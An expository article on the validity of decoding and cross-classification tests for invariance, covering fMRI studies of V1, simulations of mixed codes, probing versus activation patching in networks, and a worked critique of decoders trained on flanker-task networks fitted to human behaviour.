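In *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023) tried the transfer test on V1, a brain area whose code neuroscientists already know well. Most V1 neurons respond to edges of one orientation at one place in the visual field, so rotating a striped pattern in place activates a largely different set of neurons. V1's code for position therefore depends on orientation, although not completely, because a minority of its neurons respond to any orientation.

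Five people each spent about eight hours in a functional MRI scanner, over several sessions, looking at stripes. The stripes had one of four orientations and appeared through a wedge-shaped window in one of four positions around the centre of the screen. During the scans, the participants reported which side of a small central ring had a gap, which kept their gaze and attention away from the stripes. The experimenters trained a linear support vector machine to distinguish the top-right position from the bottom-left one using stripes of a single orientation, then tested it on all four orientations.

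Accuracy was extremely high, and significantly above chance at every new orientation in every participant. It would be wrong to conclude that V1 represents position in a way that tolerates changes in orientation, although that is how the transfer test is usually read.

The likely reason is the size of a voxel. Position changes smoothly across the surface of V1, so each position activates its own group of voxels. Neurons that prefer different orientations are packed together much more finely, so a single voxel contains neurons for all of them. When the stripes turn, the activity moves to different neurons within the same voxels, and each voxel's total activity hardly changes.

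The experimenters also swapped the roles, training decoders to report orientation at one position and testing them at the others. Eight of these ten analyses had above-chance accuracy at the training position, and two of the eight transferred. That is more than a 5% false-positive rate would predict, but with only eight analyses the excess was not quite significant (p = 0.051).

### Testing against invariance as well

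Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend combining the transfer test, which they call cross-classification, with a test that can count against invariance. They compared two such tests:

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a significant result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-classification | accuracy in the new context is at chance | a fully context-specific code |
| Classification accuracy invariance | accuracy is the same in all contexts | invariance |
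| Decoding separability | for each target value, the decoder's outputs have the same distribution in all contexts | invariance |

The decoding separability test uses the decoder's output f(x) before the threshold turns it into an answer. For each value of the target, the experimenter estimates the distribution of outputs in the training context, p₁, and in another context, p₂, and measures the distance between them:

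L1 = ∫ |p₁(z) − p₂(z)| dz

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that do not overlap. The experimenter adds the distances for all the target values and compares the total with the totals obtained after shuffling the context labels. Soto and Narasiwodeyar shuffled the labels 5,000 times.

Comparing the distributions of a decoder's outputs in two contexts can reveal changes that barely affect its accuracy. Suppose the outputs for right-pointing arrows average 6 standard deviations above the threshold in one context and 5 in the other. The decoder classifies more than 99.9999% of these arrows correctly in both contexts, but the L1 distance between the two distributions is 0.77.

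The V1 data showed the same contrast. When position was the target, the accuracy test found no failure of invariance in any participant, because accuracy was near its ceiling everywhere. The decoding separability test found failures in 17 of 20 analyses, with at least one in each participant. When orientation was the target, accuracy was much lower, and the accuracy test detected a failure in every analysis where the decoder had worked at the training position. The decoding separability test detected failures in eight of all ten analyses. It is not always the more sensitive test, because it estimates a distribution, which takes more data than estimating a percentage.

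The two kinds of test together give four possible results:

| | Transfer not significant | Transfer significant |
|---|---|---|
| **Test against invariance not significant** | inconclusive | tolerance or invariance likely |
| **Test against invariance significant** | a context-specific code, or one close to it, likely | inconclusive |

Both tests were significant for position in V1 and for the two orientation analyses that transferred, so these results are inconclusive. In these cases, the table does not support an interesting conclusion that would have been false.

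Placing a code in the top-right cell means taking a failure to find a difference as evidence of similarity. An insensitive test for departures from invariance will wrongly put many codes there.

### What passing each test implies

The reasoning behind the table comes from Soto, Vucovich and Ashby (2018), in *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations*. They extended general recognition theory, a framework from psychophysics for studying whether one property of a stimulus affects how people perceive another. They say that a population has *encoding separability* if its responses to a given target value have the same distribution in every context. This is what invariance means for noisy neurons. They proved the following chain of implications, in which the last step assumes that same-context accuracy is above chance:

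encoding separability → decoding separability → equal accuracy → above-chance transfer

None of the arrows can be reversed. The first can't because, as in the two-context formula, shifting the activations at right angles to the decoder's weights doesn't change the decoder's output. In a layer of 1,000 units, such shifts can point in any direction within a 999-dimensional space.

A failure of decoding separability proves that the code is not invariant, but a pass does not settle whether it is. Soto and colleagues argue that neuroscientists had been misusing the transfer test by relying on successful transfers, when only a failed transfer is informative about invariance. They are right about invariance, but for tolerance, a successful transfer is still direct evidence that one fixed readout works in both contexts. This requires the recorded activity to be what a later stage would receive, which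 is not the case in a brain scan.

### Tolerance created by mixing

The transfer test could have detected the minority of V1 neurons that respond to any orientation, so Soto and Narasiwodeyar simulated codes with no tolerance at all.

In Soto and Narasiwodeyar's first simulation, ten groups of neurons, called channels, encoded the target in each context. Their preferences were evenly spaced in one context and random in the other. An optimisation procedure then chose how strongly each channel contributed to each voxel, so that the voxels responded similarly in both contexts. The transfer test gave false positives far more than 5% of the time at every noise level where the decoder worked at all. Adding the accuracy test helped when noise was low, but at intermediate levels it missed the change in encoding while transfer stayed significant, so the two tests together often wrongly indicated tolerance.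 Adding the decoding separability test instead removed these false conclusions. Soto and Narasiwodeyar warn that the simulation probably overstates the separability test's sensitivity, since that test missed some failures of tolerance in the real data.

The optimisation makes this simulation look contrived, so they also calculated how much freedom a measurement has to produce exact false invariance. Let f₁(i) and f₂(i) be the channels' average responses to stimulus i in the two contexts, and let u and v be a voxel's weights for them. The voxel responds identically in both contexts if

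f₁(i) · u = f₂(i) · v

for every stimulus. With ten channels per context there are 20 weights, and four stimuli impose four equations, which leaves a 16-dimensional space of solutions. The ratio 16/20 = 0.8 is what the paper calls the *proportion nullity*. It falls as the number of stimuli rises, so an experiment with many values of the target is safer than one with two or four.

The figure of 0.8 is a share of dimensions, not of measurement models. It shows that there are many ways to get false invariance, but it does not support Soto and Narasiwodeyar's interpretation that the large majority of possible models lead to it. A flat sheet of paper has two of a room's three dimensions but takes up almost none of its volume. Similarly, weights drawn at random would almost never satisfy the four equations exactly.

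Their second simulation is better evidence that the problem arises in practice. Two separate populations had the same range of preferences for the target, each was active in only one context, and every voxel contained a mixture of both. When the mixtures matched closely, the transfer test falsely found tolerance almost 100% of the time. It still did so about 30% of the time when the experimenters added random differences five times as large as the average weight. The error arose without any optimisation. It required only that neurons with similar preferences lie close together, which is common in the cortex.

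Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure of transfer. They simulated 100 neurons in which one subset carried the target in the first context and a separate subset carried it in the second, then mixed the neurons' signals into ten sensors. When the pattern of preferences was random and differed between simulated participants, the false positive rate was the expected 5%, because mixing produced positive transfer in some participants and reversed transfer in others. The rate approached 100% when nearly all the neurons responded more strongly to the same target value, or when all participants had the same pattern.

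One suggested check is to compare the amount of transfer with the amount that two identical codes would produce. In simulations of magnetic brain recordings, false transfer was usually far below that level, but it reached about 70% of it when the two codes being compared were in the same brain area and the signal was strong. Weak but statistically significant transfer is therefore the least trustworthy.

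### What carries over to networks

None of these studies tested artificial networks, so the following is an inference from them. An experimenter who gives the decoder every unit's activation avoids the problem of mixed neurons, because the decoder receives the same numbers as the network's next layer. Sandhaeger and Siegel similarly argue that if a decoder transfers successfully on recordings of individual neurons, the brain could plausibly use the same readout.

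The problem can return if the experimenter combines units before training the decoder. In the two-unit layer described at the start, each unit carries the target in only one context, and transfer accuracy is 50%. If the experimenter averages the two units first, the average is 0.5 for every right-pointing arrow and 0 for every left-pointing one. The average is therefore invariant to context, and transfer accuracy rises to 100%.

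Averaging over channels, averaging over locations and keeping only a few projections of the activations can all have this effect. After a random projection onto k dimensions, the cosine between perpendicular axes typically has a magnitude of about 1/√k, which is 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions but 0.32 for ten. Its sign is random, so the error tends to cancel over many projections, but it doesn't tend to cancel in an average where most units respond in the same direction.

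Many image classifiers average each channel over all locations just before their last layer, so a decoder trained on those averages measures tolerance that the network has at that stage. But if the experimenter takes the same averages from an earlier layer, whose full output the network passes on, the score measures the tolerance of the averages rather than that of the layer.

An experimenter can also easily check a network for strict invariance without a decoder, by presenting two pictures that differ only in the surround and subtracting one set of activations from the other. If the network has no noise, any difference disproves invariance. Nearly every layer will fail this check, and with thousands of pictures the decoding separability test will usually be significant too, so most layers whose decoders transfer will fall in the "inconclusive" cell of the table. For networks, the size of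 the change is therefore more useful to report than its significance.

### Where the distractor has gone

A layer can give high transfer accuracy if it has lost the distractor, if it carries the distractor on an axis perpendicular to the target's, or if it carries the distractor partly along the target's axis, where it interferes a little. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter needs to hold the central arrow's direction fixed and decode the surround's direction twice, once from the whole layer and once from the single number f(x), the output of the decoder for the central arrow.

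With σ equal to 1, s of length 3 and q zero, the scores are:

| Distractor | Vector d | Transfer accuracy | Distractor read from whole layer | Distractor read from f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | zero | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| On a perpendicular axis | length 3, at right angles to s | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Interfering mildly | the same, plus 0.5 along s | 98.9% | 99.9% | 69% |

Transfer accuracy is nearly the same for all three layers. Decoding the distractor from the whole layer identifies the layer that has lost it, and decoding it from f(x) identifies the layer where it interferes. The central arrow is held fixed because the distractor can shift f(x) in opposite directions for left-pointing and right-pointing central arrows, and these shifts would cancel if the two cases were mixed.

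A linear decoder may score at chance on the distractor even when the layer carries information about it, because that information may be in a form a linear decoder can't read. Finding little or no difference between the layer's responses to matched pictures, which differ only in the distractor, is therefore better evidence that the information is absent.

In a third simulation by Soto and Narasiwodeyar, decoding the distractor again worked better than decoding the target. They defined a coefficient that runs from 0 for a fully context-specific code to 1 for an invariant one, and tried to estimate it from simulated scans. Estimates from a decoder for the target were almost uncorrelated with the true values (−0.04). Estimates from a decoder for the distractor had a correlation of 0.38, but they captured only 14% of the variation and tended to overestimate invariance.

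In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) found that networks can solve the same problem whether or not their hidden layer keeps the distractor. Their networks classified a blob by its horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in another. Networks that started with small random weights learned to represent the irrelevant position more weakly in their hidden layer, while those that started with large weights kept both positions. The networks with small initial weights learned more slowly but were less affected by noise in the input.

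They then scanned people who judged drawings of trees by branch density in one task and leaf density in the other. Early visual cortex carried each feature in both tasks. In three frontal and parietal regions, decoders trained on a feature in the task where it mattered did not reliably transfer to the task where it was irrelevant. The score in one of these regions would have been significant without the correction for multiple comparisons, so the irrelevant feature was probably weakened there rather than erased.

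### Factorisation and invariance

Neuroscientists call a code *factorised* if different variables occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, turned the difference between factorisation and invariance into two numbers. For a distractor, they are

factorisation = 1 − V(overlap)/V(distractor)

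invariance = 1 − V(distractor)/V(all)

Here V(distractor) is the variance that the distractor causes in the activations, V(all) is the variance that all the variables cause together, and V(overlap) is the part of V(distractor) that lies in the directions where the other variables cause most of their variance.

Without the random scatter, the layer with the distractor on a perpendicular axis has an invariance of 0.50 and a factorisation of 1. With mild interference, the values are 0.49 and 0.97. If the distractor is absent, invariance is 1 and factorisation is undefined, because there is no variance to divide.

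Lindsey and Issa calculated both measures from recordings of 128 sites in V4 and 128 in IT while monkeys viewed objects in different poses on different backgrounds. Both measures rose from V4 to IT. To find out whether factorisation helps a decoder, they then rotated the average responses to the 64 objects so that the differences between objects lay along the directions in which responses to a single object varied most. This left invariance unchanged, but decoders became much worse at identifying the objects. The result shows that the angle between the two kinds of variation matters, but not how much better the real angle is than a random one, because they deliberately chose a very bad arrangement.

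In artificial networks, factorisation and invariance can move in opposite directions. Lindsey and Issa tested a wide range of vision networks on 4,000 images that varied the background, lighting, object pose or camera viewpoint. The final layers of trained networks factorised all four variables more strongly than those of an untrained network. Invariance to background and lighting typically rose as well, but invariance to pose and viewpoint fell. Training had made these layers more sensitive to pose and viewpoint while separating their effects from those of the other variables. Networks with stronger factorisation also tended to predict brain activity and behaviour better across 12 datasets from monkeys and humans. Invariance to pose and viewpoint showed no such relationship. These are correlations across networks that differ in many other ways.

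*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which experimenters increased the overlap between the codes for number and proportion in 12 pretrained vision networks. Decoding accuracy fell, and removing one quantity's code did more damage to the other.

High factorisation does not guarantee transfer. An interaction q at right angles to s and d can be long enough to reduce transfer accuracy to chance without affecting this measure. It also has no effect on the factorisation terms in Wakhloo and colleagues' formula. The transfer test detects such an interaction, which is a good reason to report both factorisation and transfer accuracy.

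### Easy transfer

A context-specific code can look tolerant if the distractor changes only slightly between training and testing. Suppose a layer's coding axis has a length of 3 and turns by 1.5 degrees for every degree that an object rotates. A decoder tested on objects rotated 10 degrees from their training orientation scores 99.8%, because its axis is off by only 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, the axes are perpendicular and the decoder scores 50%. An experiment limited to small rotations would miss this failure, so a claim of tolerance should come with the range of distractor values tested.

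A low-level cue that is present in every context is harder to notice than a local cue, because it doesn't show up in the train-test matrix. In the rat experiments, for example, brightness differences made V1 look tolerant. Experimenters can remove such a cue by controlling the pictures better, or detect it by comparing the layer with raw pixels and an untrained network.

*Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports an example using decoders trained to distinguish naturalistic textures from noise at all contrasts. The experimenters then examined the pairs in which the naturalistic texture had the lower contrast. These pairs should be hard for V2 and V4, where higher contrast and naturalistic structure both tend to increase responses. The V1 decoder separated them with an average d′ of 1.2, while the V2 and V4 decoders were wrong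 on average, with d′ values of −0.79 and −0.25.

V1's neurons barely distinguish naturalistic textures from noise, although V1 appears to be the best of the three areas here. Its neurons respond slightly more to noise just after a picture appears, and the decoder had learned to label low-contrast pictures as naturalistic. That rule is correct whenever the naturalistic picture has the lower contrast. When the experimenters left out the first burst of activity, V1's performance dropped to near zero.

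### What a network carries and what it uses

A decoder can also transfer perfectly by reading information that the network does not use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that researchers can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. To find out what a network uses, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

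Huang and Chang (2025) did this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a vision transformer they had trained to count black squares and rectangles, which it did with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch by its own list of activations, called a token. The tokens exchange information at each layer. An extra token, CLS, belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole picture, which the network uses to produce its answer.

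The experimenters used *activation patching* on pairs of pictures, such as one with two objects and another with one of those objects removed. At a chosen layer, they copied a token's activations from one picture into the same place in the other, let the network finish, and recorded its answer. Separately, they trained linear decoders to report the total count from single tokens.

| Token and depth | Can a decoder read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
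|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | weakly | yes |
| Object, final layers | yes, above 90% | no |
| CLS, middle layers | yes, about 90% | no |
| CLS, final layers | yes, above 90% | yes |

In the middle layers, copying the token of an object that was present in both pictures could change the answer from one to two, although the number of objects in the picture had not changed. In the final layers, the count was easy to read from the object tokens, but replacing them did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that by then the CLS token had stopped taking in information from the other tokens.

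The pattern held across 20 pairs of pictures, but in a single trained network. The lack of effect at the end is unsurprising, since a standard vision transformer's classifier reads only the CLS token, and changes to other tokens can no longer reach it by then. Patching one token can also miss information that the network uses if other tokens carry the same information. The results still show that a decoder's accuracy is a poor guide to where a network gets its answer.

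A decoder may score highly by reading a direction that has no effect on the network's behaviour, even in a layer that the network uses. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear decoders could read many task variables from models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but removing the decoders' directions changed the models' behaviour about as little as removing random directions.

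Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one way this can happen. In ordinary least-squares regression, the weight on each principal direction of the activations is

weight = (covariance with the target) / (variance of the activations)

If the activations hardly vary along some direction, even a tiny covariance produces a very large weight, whether or not the network uses that direction. A penalty on large weights prevents this by adding a constant to the variance in the weight's denominator.

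Emneby and colleagues used linear decoders of famous people's birth years to intervene on the language model Llama-2-7B. They took the model's activations for one person, replaced the component along the decoder's direction with the value for someone born in another decade, and checked whether the model's answer moved towards that decade. With the unpenalised decoder, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a penalised decoder it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved with a direction trained specifically to change the answer. The comparison somewhat favours the penalised decoder, because the researchers chose the size of its penalty by how well the interventions worked.

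Testing on new data would have revealed the problem with the unpenalised decoder in Llama, where its error rose sharply. The same test would have missed the problem in a second, much smaller transformer, where the unpenalised decoder predicted new data about ten times more accurately than the penalised one but still had virtually no effect on the network's output. Support vector machines already penalise large weights, which should reduce the problem in most transfer tests, but the theory covers only regression on continuous targets.

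The same kind of exchange could test whether a network uses an axis that transfers between contexts. With the arrow displays, an experimenter would take the component along the decoder's axis from the network's representation of a picture whose surround points left and insert it into the representation of one whose surround points right. If the network uses that axis in both contexts, its answer should change with the inserted value.

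## A worked case: networks fitted to human flanker-task behaviour

In the flanker task, people respond more slowly and make more mistakes when the surrounding arrows, called *flankers*, point a different way from the central one. Psychologists call these differences *congruency effects*. If a network reproduces them, the flankers must influence its answers to some degree. Jaffe and colleagues built such networks in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* and used the transfer test, among other methods, to find out how this influence arises.

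Decoders trained on the networks' deepest layers with the flankers pointing one way were about 60% accurate when the flankers pointed another way. Jaffe and colleagues attributed this low accuracy to interference from the flankers, but how they selected their pictures explains most of it.

### The task and the networks

The behavioural data come from Lost in Migration, a game on the brain-training platform Lumosity. Players see a small flock of arrow-shaped birds and press a key to report which way the central bird points. The central bird can point left, right, up or down. The flankers all point the same way, which can also be any of these four directions. The flock forms a horizontal line, a vertical line, a cross or a V in one of four orientations, and it can appear almost anywhere in the window. The target variable is the central bird's direction. The distractor variables are the flankers'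 direction, the layout, and the flock's horizontal and vertical position.

Jaffe and colleagues chose 75 experienced players aged 23 to 87 and built a separate network for each, using 25,000 of the player's trials, 5,000 of which they set aside for testing. Each network has six convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, and four outputs, one for each direction. In preliminary experiments, networks with three to five layers generally failed to match human accuracy.

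The network's outputs feed a simple model of decision-making called the linear ballistic accumulator. Each possible answer has a counter that starts each trial at a random low level and rises at a rate that stays constant within the trial. For answer k, this rate is drawn from a Gaussian with mean vₖ and standard deviation 1, where vₖ is the network's output for that answer. The first counter to reach a threshold determines the answer. The response time is the time that counter takes to reach the threshold, plus a constant for seeing the picture and pressing the key.

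Jaffe and colleagues fitted the network's weights and the counters' settings together, directly to each player's answers and response times. Earlier models of this kind had trained a network to do the task first and brought in human data afterwards. The fitted models matched the players well on new pictures. Across the 75 player-model pairs, the correlation was 0.99 for average response time, 0.91 for accuracy, 0.77 for the congruency effect on response time and 0.92 for the congruency effect on accuracy.

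In the fitted models, flankers caused more mistakes by raising the mean rate for their own direction above the usual level for a wrong answer. A counter with a negative rate never reaches the threshold, so a wrong answer is possible only on trials where its rate is positive. If the mean rate for a wrong answer is −2, the rate is positive on 2.3% of trials, but if the flankers raise the mean to −1.5, it is positive on 6.7%. The flankers also lowered the mean rate for the right answer, which made responses slower.

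### Reading the central bird's direction

For the decoding experiments, Jaffe and colleagues gave each network its 5,000 held-out pictures and analysed only the *incongruent* ones, in which the central bird and the flankers point in different directions. About half of the game's trials are congruent, so on the full set a decoder could be right about half the time using only the flankers' direction.

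The decoder was a support vector machine with one sub-decoder for each direction, which separated that direction from all the others. The sub-decoder with the highest output determined the answer. Trained on pictures from all the contexts together, this pooled decoder scored 27% in layer 1, below 50% in layer 2, above 90% in layer 3 and at least 97% in layer 4.

Chance is 25% for four equally common directions, but on incongruent pictures a decoder can beat this without distinguishing the central bird from the flankers. If it detects only the flankers' direction, it can exclude that direction and pick randomly from the other three, which gives 33%. If it detects both directions in the picture but not which one belongs to the central bird, it scores 50%. Only a score above 50% shows that a layer separates the central bird from the flankers, and the networks passed 50% between layers 2 and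 3.

The size of the filters probably explains the jump. A unit in layer 1 responds to a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in a picture 128 pixels wide. The published architecture implies that the patch grows to 8 pixels across in layer 2, 18 in layer 3, 38 in layer 4 and 78 in layer 5, and that in layer 6 it is larger than the picture. These figures leave out a normalisation step, which depends on each whole map. A 3-pixel patch can contain the edge of a bird but not the arrangement of the flock. The experimenters then took the maximum of each channel's map, which discards the edge's location.

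Layer 1's near-chance transfer accuracy therefore says nothing about tolerance, because the pooled decoder could hardly read that layer either.

Between layers 4 and 6, the average unit carried less and less information about the central bird's direction, while the decoder that pooled the whole layer stayed accurate. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that the networks moved from units specialised for one direction to a code spread over many units.

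### The missing answer

Jaffe and colleagues measured transfer by training a linear decoder on one value of a distractor and testing it on all the others. For every distractor, accuracy began near 25% and rose steadily through the layers, but for the flankers' direction it was only about 60% in the deepest layers. They explain that when the models made mistakes on incongruent trials, they nearly always chose the flankers' direction, so the flankers must strongly affect the layers.

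But leaving out the congruent pictures also limits the score, because a decoder trained with the flankers pointing down never sees an example of the answer "down". The team used a program called LinearSVC from scikit-learn, a Python library, which takes its list of possible answers from the labels in the training data. Here it would build sub-decoders for left, right and up only. The test pictures, however, include many in which the central bird points down:

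| Flankers in test picture | Central bird left | Central bird right | Central bird up | Central bird down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left out | can be right | can be right | always wrong |
| right | can be right | left out | can be right | always wrong |
| up | can be right | can be right | left out | always wrong |

If the nine remaining combinations are equally common, the decoder must get a third of the test pictures wrong, so it can score at most 66.7% even if the flankers have no effect on the layer. A decoder that guesses among its three answers scores ⅔ × ⅓, or 22.2%, so the true chance level is a little lower than 25%.

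The limit hardly depends on the directions being exactly balanced. Let T(c) be the share of incongruent pictures in which the central bird points in direction c, and F(c) the share in which the flankers do. For a decoder trained with the flankers pointing in direction c,

highest possible score = 1 − T(c)/(1 − F(c))

If left and right each made up 30% of directions and up and down each made up 20%, for both the central bird and the flankers, the average limit over the four training directions would be 66.1%.

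This argument follows from the published methods, which mention no correction for the missing direction. The analysis code would show whether the team made one. *Data and models for "An image-computable model of speeded decision-making"* (Jaffe, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) also includes the trained networks and the central and flanker directions on every trial, which could be used to check the argument. The other distractors don't have this problem, because the central bird can point in any of the four directions in every layout and position.

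A score of 60% is thus about nine-tenths of the highest achievable score, which is about 67%. The missing answer accounts for 33 of the 40 percentage points between 60% and a perfect score, and interference and everything else account for the other 7 or so.

The models' mistakes show that the flankers influence the output, but they don't imply a large loss in transfer. The players were so accurate that the paper warns of ceiling effects, and the models had similar accuracy. The random variation that turns a raised flanker rate into a mistake also enters after the last layer, so it isn't in the decoder's input.

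Measuring transfer accuracy in a second set of networks could also separate the two explanations. Jaffe and colleagues trained these networks only to give the right answer, and the flankers did not reduce their accuracy. If interference causes the low transfer score, these networks should score much higher. If the missing answer causes it, they should also stay below 66.7%. The published comparison of the two kinds of network does not include transfer accuracy.

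### A code that records only which directions are present

The missing answer is not the only difficulty with using incongruent pictures. Suppose a layer has four units, one per direction, and each is active if any bird in the picture points its way. Something like this can arise when channels detect birds pointing in particular directions and the experimenter takes each channel's maximum. The code does not distinguish the central bird from the flankers:

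| Flankers | Central bird | "Left" unit | "Right" unit | "Up" unit | "Down" unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| down | right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| down | up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| left | right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| left | up | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| left | down | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last rows have the same activations but different correct answers. Yet a decoder trained with the flankers pointing down is always correct in its own context, because the "down" unit is active in every training picture and the decoder only needs to identify which of the other three units is active.

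When the flankers point left, the "left" unit is always active. If the central bird points right, the "left" and "right" units are both active and nothing favours either answer, so the decoder is correct half the time. The same happens if the central bird points up. If it points down, the decoder outputs "left" and is always wrong. Transfer accuracy is therefore (50% + 50% + 0%)/3, or 33%.

A layer can therefore reach 100% same-context accuracy without distinguishing the central bird from the others. The transfer score of 33% could also be mistaken for weak tolerance, because it is above both 25% and the true guessing rate of 22%. The pooled decoder scores only 50% on this code, so the real networks' pooled scores of 97% or more from layer 4 onwards rule out such a code in those layers. Their layer 2 scores are below 50% and so do not rule it out.

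### Repairing the score

The simplest fix is to compare flanker directions in pairs and score the decoder only on central directions that are possible in both, so that a perfectly tolerant layer scores 100%. For a decoder trained with the flankers pointing down and tested with them pointing left, these directions are right and up. The decoder keeps all three of the answers it learned, including "left", so it can still wrongly report the flankers' direction.

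Also restricting the training pictures and the possible answers to right and up would make the test far too easy. The flankers never point right or up in either context, so a decoder could get a perfect score by checking which of those two directions appears anywhere in the picture, even from the code that records only which directions are present.

A more thorough repair is to draw new pictures with all 16 combinations of central and flanker direction equally often. The flankers then carry no information about the right answer, and every answer occurs in every context. The decoder needs only the network's activations, so this requires no further network training and no human responses. The table gives the scores that each method would produce with balanced directions, assuming that the decoder gives no weight to a unit that never changes during training.

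| Test pictures and answers | Perfectly tolerant layer | Guessing | Code for which directions are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incongruent test pictures, three answers (as published) | 66.7% | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Only central directions possible in both contexts, three answers | 100% | 33.3% | 50% |
| The same, but training and answers also restricted to those two directions | 100% | 50% | 100% |
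| All 16 combinations, four answers | 100% | 25% | 50% |

The first repair needs no new decoders. It leaves out exactly the pictures that the published decoders must get wrong. With balanced directions, these are a third of all the pictures, so the repaired score is 1.5 times the published score. The deepest layers' score rises from 60% to about 90%, compared with 50% for the code that only records which directions are present. By this measure, the deep layers tolerate changes in the flankers' direction fairly well.

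The remaining 10% of errors could come from interference, but also from less training data. About half of the 5,000 held-out pictures are incongruent, so the decoder for a single flanker direction has only about 600 pictures from which to learn weights for up to 1,024 units. The pooled decoder has roughly four times as many. An experimenter could look for interference by counting how often the wrong answers match the flankers, after leaving out the pictures that the decoder had to get wrong. Including them would distort the count, because a decoder that can't answer "down" may well give the flankers' direction instead.

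### What happens to the flankers' direction

If the deep layers tolerate the flankers fairly well, they might be discarding the flankers' direction. Jaffe and colleagues tested this by training decoders to classify the distractors' features. Accuracy for the flankers' direction and the layout rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and then fell. Accuracy for position kept rising until the second-to-last layer and then dropped slightly. The flankers' direction was still easy to decode in the later layers, although the information about it in single units fell more sharply than decoding accuracy did.

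The distractors all affect human behaviour, so it would have been surprising if the models had retained no information about them. Horizontal position influenced response times in 72 of the 75 players, vertical position in 69 and layout in 60. Many players, for example, were slower when the flock was near the edge of the window. The models reproduced these effects reasonably well.

Psychologists often attribute congruency effects to incomplete suppression of irrelevant information. If so, networks that carry more information about the flankers should have larger congruency effects. The team measured this information in each of the seven layers, by decoding accuracy and by the information in single units, and correlated each measure with the congruency effects on accuracy and response time. Only one of the 28 correlations was significantly positive.

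This fits the two-context formula, in which flankers interfere only through the component of their effect along the decoder's weights, however easy they are to decode. The lack of correlation with decoding accuracy is weak evidence on its own, though, because if the flankers are easy to decode in nearly every network, accuracy varies too little between networks for a correlation to show up. The information in single units was much further from its maximum, so the lack of correlation there is more convincing.

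### Subspace alignment

The next step was to measure the angle between the two codes. The decoder for the central bird's direction has four sub-decoders, and the weights of each define a direction in activation space. Together, these four directions span a subspace, a flat region of up to four dimensions, just as two arrows drawn from one point span a plane. The weights of the four sub-decoders for the flankers' direction span another subspace.

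Two lines form a single angle, but two four-dimensional subspaces form four, called *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. To compute them, one finds four perpendicular directions of length 1 that span each subspace and writes them as the rows of two matrices, V₁ and V₂. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of V₁V₂ᵀ. Jaffe and colleagues averaged these cosines to get a number they call *subspace alignment*:

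alignment = ¼ (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂ + cos θ₃ + cos θ₄)

The alignment is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are completely perpendicular. Values in between are ambiguous. Subspaces that share two directions and are perpendicular in the other two have an alignment of 0.5, but so do subspaces with all four angles at 60 degrees.

The subspaces for the central bird's direction and the flankers' direction were closely aligned in layer 3, the first layer where both could be decoded well. Jaffe and colleagues infer that the networks first develop a common code for the direction of any bird. In later layers, the two subspaces became increasingly perpendicular, as if the networks were separating the central bird's direction from the flankers'.

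Alignment could fall in the last two layers just because they are wider. Two random four-dimensional subspaces in a space of K dimensions have an average squared cosine of 4/K, so a typical cosine is about 0.18 for 128 units but 0.06 for 1,024. Width can't explain a fall among layers 3 to 5, which all have 128 channels.

When networks were compared at the same layer, those with higher alignment had larger congruency effects on accuracy from layer 4 onwards. The paper proposes that when the subspaces overlap, part of the flankers' signal enters the subspace that carries the central bird's direction. Later layers would then pass on this mixture, which would raise the rate for the flankers' direction at the output and cause mistakes.

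Alignment did not correlate with the congruency effect on response time in any layer. This fits how the flankers affect the counters, since they cause extra mistakes mainly by raising the rate for their own direction, and slower responses mainly by lowering the rate for the right answer. But it means the geometry accounts for differences in only one of the two congruency effects.

The evidence is a correlation across 75 networks, all trained from the same random initial weights. This removes one source of irrelevant variation, but the pattern might differ with other initial weights. The correlation is also less informative in the last layer than in layer 4, because the network's outputs are weighted sums of the last layer's activations. The flankers must affect those sums for the outputs to reproduce a player's mistakes. A stronger test would be to remove the flankers' signal from the central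 bird's subspace in layer 4, run the remaining layers, and see whether the congruency effect shrinks.

### Networks trained only to give the right answer

Jaffe and colleagues also trained 75 networks of the same design on the same pictures, but trained them to output the true direction of the central bird instead of the player's answer. These *task-optimised* networks had no congruency effect on accuracy. Their alignment was lower than the fitted networks' in every layer from the third onwards, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

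Decoders could read the flankers' direction about equally well from layers 5 and 6 of both kinds of network, so the task-optimised networks had not erased this information. They encoded it along directions in activation space that overlapped less with the code for the central bird than in the networks fitted to human behaviour. This comparison is useful because it doesn't rely on small differences among networks fitted to different people.

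The flankers still had some effect on the task-optimised networks, which were more confident on congruent pictures than on incongruent ones. If higher confidence means faster responses, as in several earlier models, these networks would have a congruency effect on response time but not on accuracy. Testing this properly would require adding counters and fitting them to human data.

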